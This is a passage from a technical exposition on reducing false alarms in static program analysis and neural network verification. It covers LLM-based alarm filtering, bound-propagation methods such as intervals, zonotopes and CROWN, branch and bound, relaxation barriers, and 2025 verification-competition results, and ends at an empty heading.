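Another way to shorten the list is to have a large language model read each alarm and dismiss those it classifies as false. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, covering null pointers, out-of-bounds array accesses and divisions by zero. Tencent's reviewers had already judged 328 of them false and 105 real. The researchers asked a model each question three times and took the majority answer.

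Simple prompts worked badly. A method called LLM4PFA did much better by combining the model with static analysis, which extracts the conditions under which the program could get from the source of a bad value to the point of failure. The method then uses the model to assess, from the surrounding code, whether those conditions can all hold. If they cannot, the failure is impossible and the alarm is false.

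| Model | Simple prompt: false alarms removed | Simple prompt: real bugs dismissed | LLM4PFA: false alarms removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs dismissed | LLM4PFA: cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% | $0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% | $0.120 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% | $0.0056 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% | $0.0025 |

With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would cut the list from 433 alarms to about 112, of which 92 are real. The share of false alarms would fall from 76% to about 17%, which is within Coverity's target, but the model would also dismiss about 13 real bugs. With GPT-4o, the list would be even shorter, but the model would dismiss about 26 real bugs.

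Even at $0.12 an alarm, checking the whole set with a model costs about $52. The same work would take people about 127 hours, at 10 minutes per inspection and with a second inspection for each false alarm. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could replace at least one of the two rounds of human review.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a system. An older classifier in the same study, LineVul, reached 76% accuracy by calling every alarm false, which removed all the real bugs along with the false alarms.

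The figures for the language models could be too high or too low. Du and colleagues left out alarms whose status the reviewers could not settle and alarms with missing code, which may have made the test easier than daily work. But the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so a repeat of the study would probably find fewer mistakes.

Other studies report similar reductions. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) describes a system that cut the false alarms of Semgrep, a security analyser, from 225 to 20 and the average time to review an alarm by 91%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that general coding agents can filter out most false alarms from security analysers but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. It also warns that some earlier classifiers, trained on past alarms, performed well partly because information about the test cases had leaked into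 their training data.

Engineers can also change the analyser instead of filtering its output. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) traced 500 false alarms to their causes in the source code. CodeQL searches code with queries that describe suspicious patterns. Refining these queries removed 409 of the 500 and kept 7 of 8 real alarms, though eight cases are too few to say how often refinement loses a real bug. The Astrée team also removed alarms by fixing shared causes, but each of its refinements had to preserve soundness. CodeQL queries have no soundness guarantee, so narrowing one can lose real bugs.

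### A model's opinion and a checked proof

Deleting alarms because a model classified them as false breaks soundness, even if the model is very accurate. Suppose a sound analyser raises 50 alarms on a program and a model classifies them all as false. That doesn't prove that those 50 places in the code are safe. In the Tencent study, between 4% and 7% of the alarms that LLM4PFA dismissed were real bugs. A better model would lower that figure, but the guarantee would still depend on the model being right about every alarm it dismissed.

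The same problem arises if a model supplies facts that the analyser does not check. *Trusting the Tool* describes IRIS, in which a language model works out the specifications that an analyser uses to track untrusted data through a program. If the model fails to list a place where such data enters, the analyser may never track that data, and engineers will then have no alarm to review.

A model can help without this risk if something else checks its output. For example, it could suggest where Astrée should use partitioning, as the Airbus engineers did for their table function. Astrée would then repeat the analysis and either prove the property or raise the alarm again, so a bad suggestion could not produce a false proof.

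A model could also write a complete proof and run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker would reject any proof that contained a mistake, so the model's error rate would not affect the guarantee. The guarantee would depend on the checker and on the formal statement of the property, so an engineer would still have to confirm that the statement describes the actual program and rules out the error in the alarm.

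## Why does a neural network verifier raise false alarms?

Most of the alarms that Airbus removed came from a few pieces of code, such as SYNC and the table function, which Astrée's abstract domains described too loosely. A ReLU network instead repeats the same two operations, weighted sums and ReLUs, many times, and a verifier loses precision on them in two ways. It may lose the dependence between nodes that share inputs, as interval arithmetic does with x − x. It may also have to enclose the bent graph of a ReLU in straight lines that leave a gap around it.

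A network with two inputs is enough to show both errors. Let x₁ and x₂ each take any value between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses these layers as the start of a slightly larger example. If y₁ and y₂ are both positive, z is their sum, 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, z equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, z is 0. The true range of z is 0 to 2, so "z ≤ 3.5" and "z ≤ 2.5" are both true.

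### Intervals

Interval analysis stores only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each node. The upper bound of a weighted sum combines the upper bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. The lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. In the example:

- y₁ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]
- y₂ lies in [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]
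- ReLU(y₁) and ReLU(y₂) each lie in [0, 2]
- z lies in [0, 4]

The analysis can prove neither property, so it raises two false alarms. All of the excess comes from lost dependence, because the intervals don't record that both nodes use the same x₂. The outputs can't both equal 2, since y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The possible pairs (y₁, y₂) fill only the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square that the two intervals describe.

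The ReLUs add no error here, because [0, 2] is exactly the range of each one taken separately.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep some of the dependence between nodes. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier built on zonotopes. DeepZ writes each node as a central value plus multiples of "noise symbols", which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Nodes can share a noise symbol, and this sharing records how they depend on each other.

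In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so

y₁ = e₁ + e₂ and y₂ = e₁ − e₂.

These expressions are exact, as such expressions are for any weighted sum. A node's range is its central value plus or minus the total size of its multiples, so y₁ and y₂ both lie in [−2, 2], as before.

The ReLUs are harder. A zonotope is exact for a ReLU that is always active (l ≥ 0) or always inactive (u ≤ 0). But if l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided ("unstable" in the research literature), and a zonotope cannot follow the bend in its graph. DeepZ encloses the graph in a parallelogram and replaces ReLU(y) with

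λy + μ + μe,  where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here e is a new noise symbol, which covers every height inside the parallelogram. This choice of λ gives the parallelogram the smallest possible area. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are ½, so

- ReLU(y₁) becomes ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₃
- ReLU(y₂) becomes ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₄
- z becomes 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The two e₂ terms cancel because DeepZ tracks dependence. DeepZ's range for z is 1 ± (1 + ½ + ½), or [−1, 3]. It can therefore prove "z ≤ 3.5" but still raises a false alarm on "z ≤ 2.5".

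The parallelogram gives a lower bound of −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. Its bottom edge is the line ½y, which falls to −1 at y = −2, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A verifier can run both analyses and keep the better bound at each end, which gives [0, 3].

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly, the analysis in the 2019 paper, bounds each node's value above and below by linear expressions in earlier nodes. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, works in essentially the same way. LeCates and Wu (2026) treat the two as equivalent in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

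For an undecided ReLU, the upper bound is the straight line that joins the ends of its graph, from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)  for l < 0 < u.

The graph never rises above this line because it bends upwards. The lower bound is a line through the origin, ReLU(x) ≥ αx, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, with α = 0, each ReLU satisfies

0 ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ ½y + 1.

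The verifier now works backwards from the output, replacing each node with its bound in terms of earlier nodes. This is called back-substitution:

- z ≤ (½y₁ + 1) + (½y₂ + 1)
- z ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2
- z ≤ x₁ + 2
- z ≤ 3

The lower bounds give z ≥ 0, so the range is [0, 3]. This again proves "z ≤ 3.5" but not "z ≤ 2.5".

The improvement over intervals depends on going all the way back to the inputs. If the verifier had stopped at the first line and used y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 2, it would have got a bound of 4. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes how DeepPoly computes a numerical bound at every layer on the way back and keeps the best one.

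The dependence error is now gone, and the remaining error comes from the gap between each ReLU's output and its upper line. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both y₁ and y₂ are 1, so each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. The two gaps of ½ add up to the excess of 1. The gap is widest at an input of 0, where the ReLU's graph bends, and its height there is −ul/(u − l). This height is 1 in the example, and it doubles if l and u both double.

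Other activation functions also leave gaps. The relaxation of a ReLU is exact once the verifier has determined the sign of the input, but the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, so straight lines leave a gap unless its input is a single known value. Attention, the central operation in language models, needs its own relaxations.

A verifier can also lose track of the dependence between two outputs when it compares them at the last step. In their 2025 survey, Singh and colleagues work through a small classifier that should keep its answer when each input changes by up to 0.3. DeepPoly cannot prove this from separate ranges for the two scores, because the ranges overlap. It can prove it by applying back-substitution to the difference between the scores, which it finds is at least 0.2. Zonotopes also succeed this way, with a bound of 0.11. Intervals fail, but would succeed if each input could change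 by only up to 0.15.

### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line for a ReLU is fixed, but the verifier has to choose the slope of the lower line. DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so the slope is 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. In the example the areas are equal. The 2019 paper uses 0, while *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses 1 for ReLUs with the same input range. With slope 1, the lower lines give only z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2.

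The verifier could instead use both lower bounds, ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x. Together with the upper line, they enclose the graph in a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains it. DeepPoly uses only one lower bound per ReLU because with two, back-substitution through 100 undecided ReLUs could produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of constraints. Linear programming can use the triangles without listing every combination, but a tool may need to solve two linear programs for every ReLU to find its input range.

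Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, took a different approach, now known as α-CROWN. It treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and searches for the ones that give the best bound. If L(x, α) is the lower bound that back-substitution produces, α-CROWN looks for

the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α).

Once the slopes α are fixed, L is linear in x, so its minimum over x has a simple formula. The search over α uses gradient descent, which may miss the best slopes, but the result is still sound because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

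A third property of the example, "z ≥ x₁", shows why this helps. It is true because ReLU(y) is never less than ½y, so z is at least ½y₁ + ½y₂, which equals x₁. A verifier has to show that z − x₁ is never negative:

- With both slopes at 0, z − x₁ ≥ −x₁, which can be as low as −1.
- With both slopes at 1, z − x₁ ≥ 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, which can also be as low as −1.
- With both slopes at ½, z − x₁ ≥ x₁ − x₁ = 0, which proves the property.

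DeepPoly's rule never sets the slope of the ReLU's lower bound to ½, so it raises a false alarm that α-CROWN can remove. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, also proves the property because the bottom edge of its parallelogram happens to have slope ½.

| Analysis | Bounds on z | z ≤ 3.5 | z ≤ 2.5 | z ≥ x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] | true | true | true |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
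| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | proved | false alarm | proved |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | [0, 3] | proved | false alarm | false alarm |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] | proved | false alarm | false alarm |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | [0, 3] | proved | false alarm | proved |

No domain in the table is best for everything, though linear bounds often do better than zonotopes in practice. Fast-Lin, an early linear-bound method, always gives a ReLU's lower line the same slope as its upper line. The later method CROWN chooses the lower slope for each ReLU separately, and it proved robustness up to distances as much as 26% larger than Fast-Lin did.

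Optimising the slopes cannot remove the false alarm on "z ≤ 2.5". Both ReLUs enter z with a positive weight, so the upper bound on z uses only their upper lines, which do not depend on α. LeCates and Wu point out that the lower slopes affect an upper bound when a ReLU enters with a negative weight. For example, the true maximum of ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂) is 2. The lines give an upper bound of 2 if the lower slope for y₂ is 0, but 3 if it is 1.

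Linear programming with the full triangles cannot remove this alarm either. The triangles still allow both ReLUs to output 1.5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the bound stays at 3. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming if both methods start from the same input ranges for the ReLUs. α-CROWN can find a tighter bound because it can also use the slopes to narrow the input ranges of later ReLUs, whereas the linear program keeps these ranges fixed.

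To prove "z ≤ 2.5", a verifier has to consider the two ReLUs together or split the problem into cases.

### How the errors compound with depth

The error from lost dependence can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Suppose a network repeatedly applies the first layer of the example, without ReLUs. Two applications turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so ten turn it into (32x₁, 32x₂), and each output lies between −32 and 32. The intervals double in width at every application, so after ten they run from −1,024 to 1,024 and are 32 times too wide. After twenty they are 1,024 times too wide. Zonotopes and linear bounds remain exact, because the network contains only weighted sums.

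ReLU gaps compound through the input ranges of later ReLUs. Add one more node to the original example:

t = ReLU(z − 2).

Since z never exceeds 2, this ReLU is always inactive and t is always 0. A verifier that knew this would treat the node exactly. But linear bounds give z ≤ 3, so the input z − 2 appears to lie between −2 and 1, and the verifier treats the ReLU as undecided. It then adds an upper line with slope ⅓:

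t ≤ ⅓(z − 2 + 2) = ⅓z ≤ 1.

The verifier now raises a false alarm on the property "t ≤ 0.5", although this ReLU needed no relaxation. The error in z has created a new gap, which widens the input ranges of any later ReLUs.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split CROWN across two graphics processors to save memory. To reduce communication between the processors, they used intervals instead of CROWN to find the input ranges of some ReLUs, and measured how much this loosened the output bounds. They tested networks from the 2022 verification competition that classify handwritten digits. On the smallest network, where the change affected no ReLUs, the output bounds were the same apart from rounding. On a network with two more layers, the lower bound was up to 5.64 worse, and with another two layers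 it was up to 792 worse. The bounds were still sound, but an error of several hundred would probably exceed the difference between the scores of any two labels.

Depth and size do not determine precision on their own. The 2025 survey notes that a domain may prove a property of a large network and fail on a smaller one, because the result also depends on the property and on how the developers trained the network. The region matters too, since a wider region leaves more ReLUs undecided and widens the gap around each one. DeepZ's results on a network of 34,688 hidden nodes, which its developers had trained to be easier to verify, illustrate this:

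| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | Robustness properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |

Some of this decline may reflect real violations, since a wider region contains more images that the network could misclassify. The analysis also took more than three times as long, because every undecided ReLU adds a noise symbol that DeepZ must carry through the remaining layers.

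### What each domain costs

Suppose a network has n layers of N nodes each, and every node uses all the nodes in the layer before it. Running the network once takes about nN² multiplications. Interval analysis takes about twice as many, because it computes two bounds for each node.

Linear bounds take far more computation than intervals, because the verifier needs an input range for every ReLU before it can draw its lines. It therefore repeats back-substitution for each node, and each repetition can take as much computation as running the whole network. Müller and colleagues estimate the total to be on the order of n²N³ operations for n layers of N nodes each. With 10 layers of 1,000 nodes, that is about 10¹¹, compared with about 10⁷ for intervals.

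| Domain | Order of running time | Main demand on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | nN² | two numbers per node |
| Zonotopes | n²N³ if most ReLUs are undecided | one multiple per node for every noise symbol, up to about nN of them |
| Linear bounds | n²N³ | an N × N table of coefficients during back-substitution |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | n²N³ for every step of the search | the same table, plus slopes for the undecided ReLUs |

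These are worst-case figures. A tool can skip back-substitution for a ReLU if interval bounds already determine the sign of its input, or it can stop after a few layers and accept a looser bound. Many image networks are convolutional, so each node uses only a small patch of the previous layer and most of the coefficients are zero.

Müller and colleagues used these savings in GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Standard implementations ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 nodes. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network with a million nodes in about 35 milliseconds.

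Memory often runs out before time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 nodes. The weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but analyzing 2,048 input regions at once required nearly 27 gigabytes. When they combined α-CROWN with case splitting, the slopes, not the weights, took up the most memory.

More expressive domains have other drawbacks. General convex polyhedra, which allow any number of linear constraints among the nodes, are exact on weighted sums, but the best way to handle a ReLU takes exponential time. Tropical polyhedra, which use constraints built from maxima, are exact on ReLUs but lose precision on weighted sums.

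### Why nobody can tailor a domain to one network

Astrée's ellipse for digital filters worked because control engineers had chosen a known formula and used it throughout the program. The fix for the table function worked because an engineer could see that the lower and upper entries were neighbours.

One could do the same for the two-input network. A domain that recorded |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2 could prove that z never exceeds 2, which would remove all the false alarms about the upper bound. But this relation is easy to find only because every weight is 1 or −1. In a trained network, a node may add up hundreds of inputs with weights such as 0.97 and −0.04, which nobody chose for a reason that a domain could use. Retraining the network from a different random start would give different weights and different relations between the nodes, so a domain built for the first version might be useless for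 the second. In contrast, many of Astrée's repairs carried over to the next program in the family.

The 2025 survey also notes that individual nodes, unlike program variables, have no meaning, so an engineer cannot easily tell whether a wide range comes from the network's real behaviour or from lost precision in the analysis.

Existing domains from program analysis do not help much either. Astrée's octagons relate only two variables at a time, but even y₁ = x₁ + x₂ involves three. According to the survey, octagons are no more precise than intervals on the weighted sums in a network, and they require more computation.

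Developers can specialise a verifier to a network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections without the weights. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Scepter, that works out in advance which coefficients each step will need and generates a program for that architecture. Scepter completed DeepPoly's analysis of a network with 13.6 million nodes, while the largest that any competing implementation of DeepPoly completed had about 968,000. But the paper also proves that, apart from rounding, Scepter gives the same bounds as the general analysis, so it cannot prove any property that DeepPoly fails to prove when it runs to completion.

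Developers can also improve the rule a domain uses to handle a particular activation function. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write these rules. A separate tool checks that each rule is sound for every possible input range and returns a counterexample if it is not. The method produced precise rules for functions that earlier research had not covered. But each rule applies to an activation function wherever it appears, so it uses no information about a particular network.

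Of these methods, α-CROWN is most like Airbus's tuning, because its slopes depend on the actual weights. However, α-CROWN searches for slopes for one property and one region, so it has to repeat the search for the next image, whereas Airbus could fix SYNC once and remove alarms throughout the program.

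## Can more computation remove the false alarms?

In the previous section, even the best analysis of the two-input network left the upper bound on z at 3, so it could not prove the true property "z ≤ 2.5". A verifier with more time can close the gaps above the ReLUs by splitting the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Once the verifier fixes the signs of y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, both ReLUs are linear, and it needs no relaxation:

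| y₁ | y₂ | z equals | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ | 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | y₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls under one of these cases, so z never exceeds 2 and the false alarm is gone.

In practice a verifier doesn't list all the cases at the start. It bounds the whole problem first, and if the bound is too loose it picks an undecided ReLU, splits on its sign, and bounds each half. It then repeats this on any half that is still unproved. Suppose it splits on y₁:

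- If y₁ ≤ 0, then z = ReLU(y₂) ≤ ½y₂ + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property for this half.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, then z ≤ y₁ + ½y₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which is no better than before.

Splitting the second half on y₂ lowers its bound to 2, so three cases are enough. If the property were false, the verifier would eventually reach a case where every sign was fixed and the exact maximum exceeded the limit. The input that gave this maximum would be a real counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks.

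Splitting k undecided ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases. For example, the summed outputs of ten copies of the example network, each with its own two inputs, never exceed 20, but linear bounds give 30. To prove that the total is at most 20.5, the verifier has to split every copy, because a single unsplit copy leaves the bound at 21. Each copy needs three cases, which combine with those of the other copies, so the proof takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. The same proof for twenty copies, with only 40 ReLUs, takes about 3.5 billion cases.

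A verifier that treated the ten copies one at a time would need only 30 cases. Astrée's partitioning saves cases in this way. It merges the cases for each table once they are no longer needed, so the cases for two tables add rather than multiply. A neural network verifier could do the same here because the copies are independent. But in a trained network, later layers usually mix the outputs of many neurons that depend on the same inputs, so merging the cases early would lose the relationships that the split had recovered.

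How much a split helps also depends on which ReLU is split. If a ReLU can change the output by no more than 0.01, splitting on it can double the work while barely tightening the bound. Verifiers therefore use rules of thumb to pick the split likely to tighten the bound most.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, which divides the input region into smaller boxes. In the example, linear bounds give z ≤ 1.34 when x₁ ≤ 0 and z ≤ 2.67 when x₁ ≥ 0. Halving the range of x₂ in the second case lowers its bound to exactly 2.5, so the verifier can prove the property with three boxes. PyRAT splits inputs this way on small networks. The method suits problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

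### Shortening the search

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021. It computes linear bounds and runs branch and bound on graphics processors, and uses several other techniques to reduce the number of cases.

One of them is β-CROWN. Fixing a sign makes a ReLU exact, but it also rules out some inputs, and ordinary back-substitution ignores that. Suppose the verifier is working on the case y₁ ≤ 0 and needs a lower bound on −y₁. Over all inputs −y₁ can be as low as −2, but in this case it is never below 0. β-CROWN adds a term to the expression and bounds

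−y₁ + βy₁, where β ≥ 0.

Since y₁ ≤ 0, the extra term cannot increase the expression. Any lower bound on the new expression, even one computed over all inputs, is therefore a valid lower bound on −y₁ in this case. With β = 1 the expression is always 0, which gives the best possible bound. The verifier searches for β the same way α-CROWN searches for slopes, and a poor choice loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

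Cutting planes are extra inequalities that always hold for the network but not always for its relaxation. Kaulen and colleagues list two components of α,β-CROWN that use them, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS obtains its inequalities from the branch-and-bound search. Let s₁ be 1 if a ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define s₂ the same way for a second ReLU. If the verifier has already proved the property for every input that makes both active, any counterexample must satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, and the verifier can add this inequality to all the remaining cases. This helps most when the verifier fixed many ReLUs to close a case, say twenty, but only two mattered, because the inequality also removes every other case in which those two have the same states. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, does something similar with logical clauses, a technique from solvers for problems like 3-SAT.

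Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, shrink the region that the verifier still has to check. The example shows how much this can help. Back-substitution gave z ≤ x₁ + 2 on the way to the bound of 3. This already proves "z ≤ 2.5" wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so a counterexample would need x₁ to be between 0.5 and 1. For these inputs, y₁ and y₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines of the ReLUs are closer to their graphs:

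z ≤ 0.8(y₁ + 0.5) + 0.8(y₂ + 0.5) = 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting on any ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that the technique more than halved both the problem size and the running time when it checked proofs that a neural controller keeps a system stable. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also repeatedly narrows the inputs to those that might break the property.

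A verifier can use a spurious counterexample to decide where to refine its analysis. In the example, the relaxation reaches its maximum of 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but running the network on this input gives z = 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier can split on the ReLUs whose relaxed and real outputs differ most, or bound them more tightly, and try again until it finds a proof or a real counterexample. Program verification researchers call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It automates part of what the Airbus engineers did by hand, but a split, like α-CROWN's slopes, helps only with the property and region being verified.

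### The convex relaxation barrier

A relaxation that made the first bound exact would reduce the need for splitting. The triangle is the tightest relaxation for analyses that relax one ReLU at a time, and it left the bound at 3. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this weakness is general, a result that became known as the convex relaxation barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes the result as a proof that no relaxation of one ReLU at a time gives exact bounds for every ReLU network.

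Even a network with one ReLU can run into the barrier. The larger of two numbers is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the answer. But when x₁ = x₂ = 1, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output ½ instead of the correct 0, so the upper bound is 1.5.

A developer can sometimes avoid this by computing the same function with a different network, since precision depends on how the function is written. This often works for functions of a single input. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that every such function that is convex and made of straight pieces has a network for which DeepPoly's bounds are exact. The same is not true of interval bounds. With two inputs, the approach can fail, because no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

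### Treating several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds a group of ReLUs jointly. In the example network, y₁ and y₂ always lie in the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, and a ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input. Therefore

ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) ≤ |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2,

which gives z ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splitting. For the ten copies, ten such inequalities give the exact bound of 20 in a single pass, where branch and bound needed 59,049 cases.

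This works only if the verifier uses the diamond. With only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, a joint relaxation of the ReLUs would be no tighter than the two triangles.

The amount of computation grows quickly with group size. A layer with 1,000 undecided ReLUs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and an exact description of a group of k may have to cover 2ᵏ combinations of signs. A tool must therefore choose a limited number of small groups, and may miss one that would remove the false alarm. The first method of this kind, k-ReLU, considers up to k undecided ReLUs at a time. It doesn't help with the network that computes the larger of two numbers, because that network has only one ReLU. Mao and colleagues get the exact bound for that network by relating the ReLU's output to x₂ as well.

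They also prove that joint relaxations have a barrier of their own. Let x₁ and x₂ again lie between −1 and 1, and let

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

(Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v).) The input (−1, −1) gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, and the input (−1, 1) gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2. A convex set that contains two points also contains the line between them, so any convex description of this layer must include the midpoint, u₁ = u₂ = 1, where f is 0. The network never reaches that point, because when u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of f is 1, so f ≥ 0.5 is true, but no analysis that describes one layer at a time with a convex set can prove it, even if it treats all the ReLUs in the layer jointly. Multiplying the output by 1,000 also multiplies the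 error in the bound by 1,000, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

Describing several layers together does not remove the barrier either, even if the analysis covers a large fixed fraction of the layers at a time, such as 90%. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting extra layers that only copy their inputs, until the two parts of the network that must be analyzed together are too far apart for the analysis to cover both. Only an analysis that covers all the layers at once avoids the barrier, and it amounts to solving the original problem. They extend the result to sigmoids and similar functions, and they have checked their proofs by computer.

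These theorems show that any given relaxation fails on some networks, but not how often it fails on trained ones. They also don't apply to branch and bound, because splitting can divide a set like this one into convex pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with the best joint relaxation of each layer never needs more cases in the worst case than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound, so the proof may not be faster.

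### How many problems stay open

The annual competition gives some idea of how well these techniques work in practice. The tools run on machines of equal cost, and the time limits for all the problems in one benchmark normally total no more than six hours. The organisers rescale the points described earlier so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, so the raw counts are a better guide to false alarms than the scores.

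In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track. It proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples, which left 124 problems (4.6%) without a verdict. All of these came from four of the 16 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | No verdict | True properties left unproved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 labels) | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 (35.5%) | 42% |
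| CORA (digits and photographs, short time limit) | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 (15%) | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 labels) | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 (12.5%) | 15% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, small camera movements) | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 (1%) | 1% |
| The other 12 | 2,019 | 1,140 | 879 | 0 | 0% |
| All 16 | 2,699 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 124 (4.6%) | 8% |

The last column assumes that every open problem is a false alarm. It shows that the share of solved problems can be misleading. On the CORA benchmark, the winner solved 85% of the problems, but mostly by finding counterexamples. It proved only 22 properties, and up to 27 more may be true.

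The winner's results are also more reliable than the highest count on each benchmark, because some of the other tools' extra proofs were wrong.

Computation has removed all the false alarms for some networks. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each problem. When Katz and colleagues first worked on these properties, the proofs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. This is the closest neural network verification has come to Astrée's result on the A340, though the ACAS Xu networks are very small.

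None of these percentages is the false-alarm rate that a user should expect on a new network. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, both proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, and the vision transformer benchmark leave out images for which plain CROWN could prove robustness, so a random sample of images would leave a smaller share open. But other choices make the tools look better. Two-fifths of the problems in the main track come from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have only 128 ReLUs each. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participating teams vote for it. On the nine benchmarks in the extended track, which got fewer votes, the winner left 143 of 749 problems open, or 19%.

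One of those nine, Relusplitter, makes problems harder on purpose. It takes a network from an earlier competition and rewrites it to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. For example, a ReLU that is always active outputs its input y unchanged, and for any number c,

y = c + ReLU(y − c) − ReLU(c − y).

If c lies within the range of y, this replaces one decided ReLU with two undecided ones. The winner left 49 of the 220 Relusplitter problems unsolved, including some on the original networks.

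### The 2026 competition

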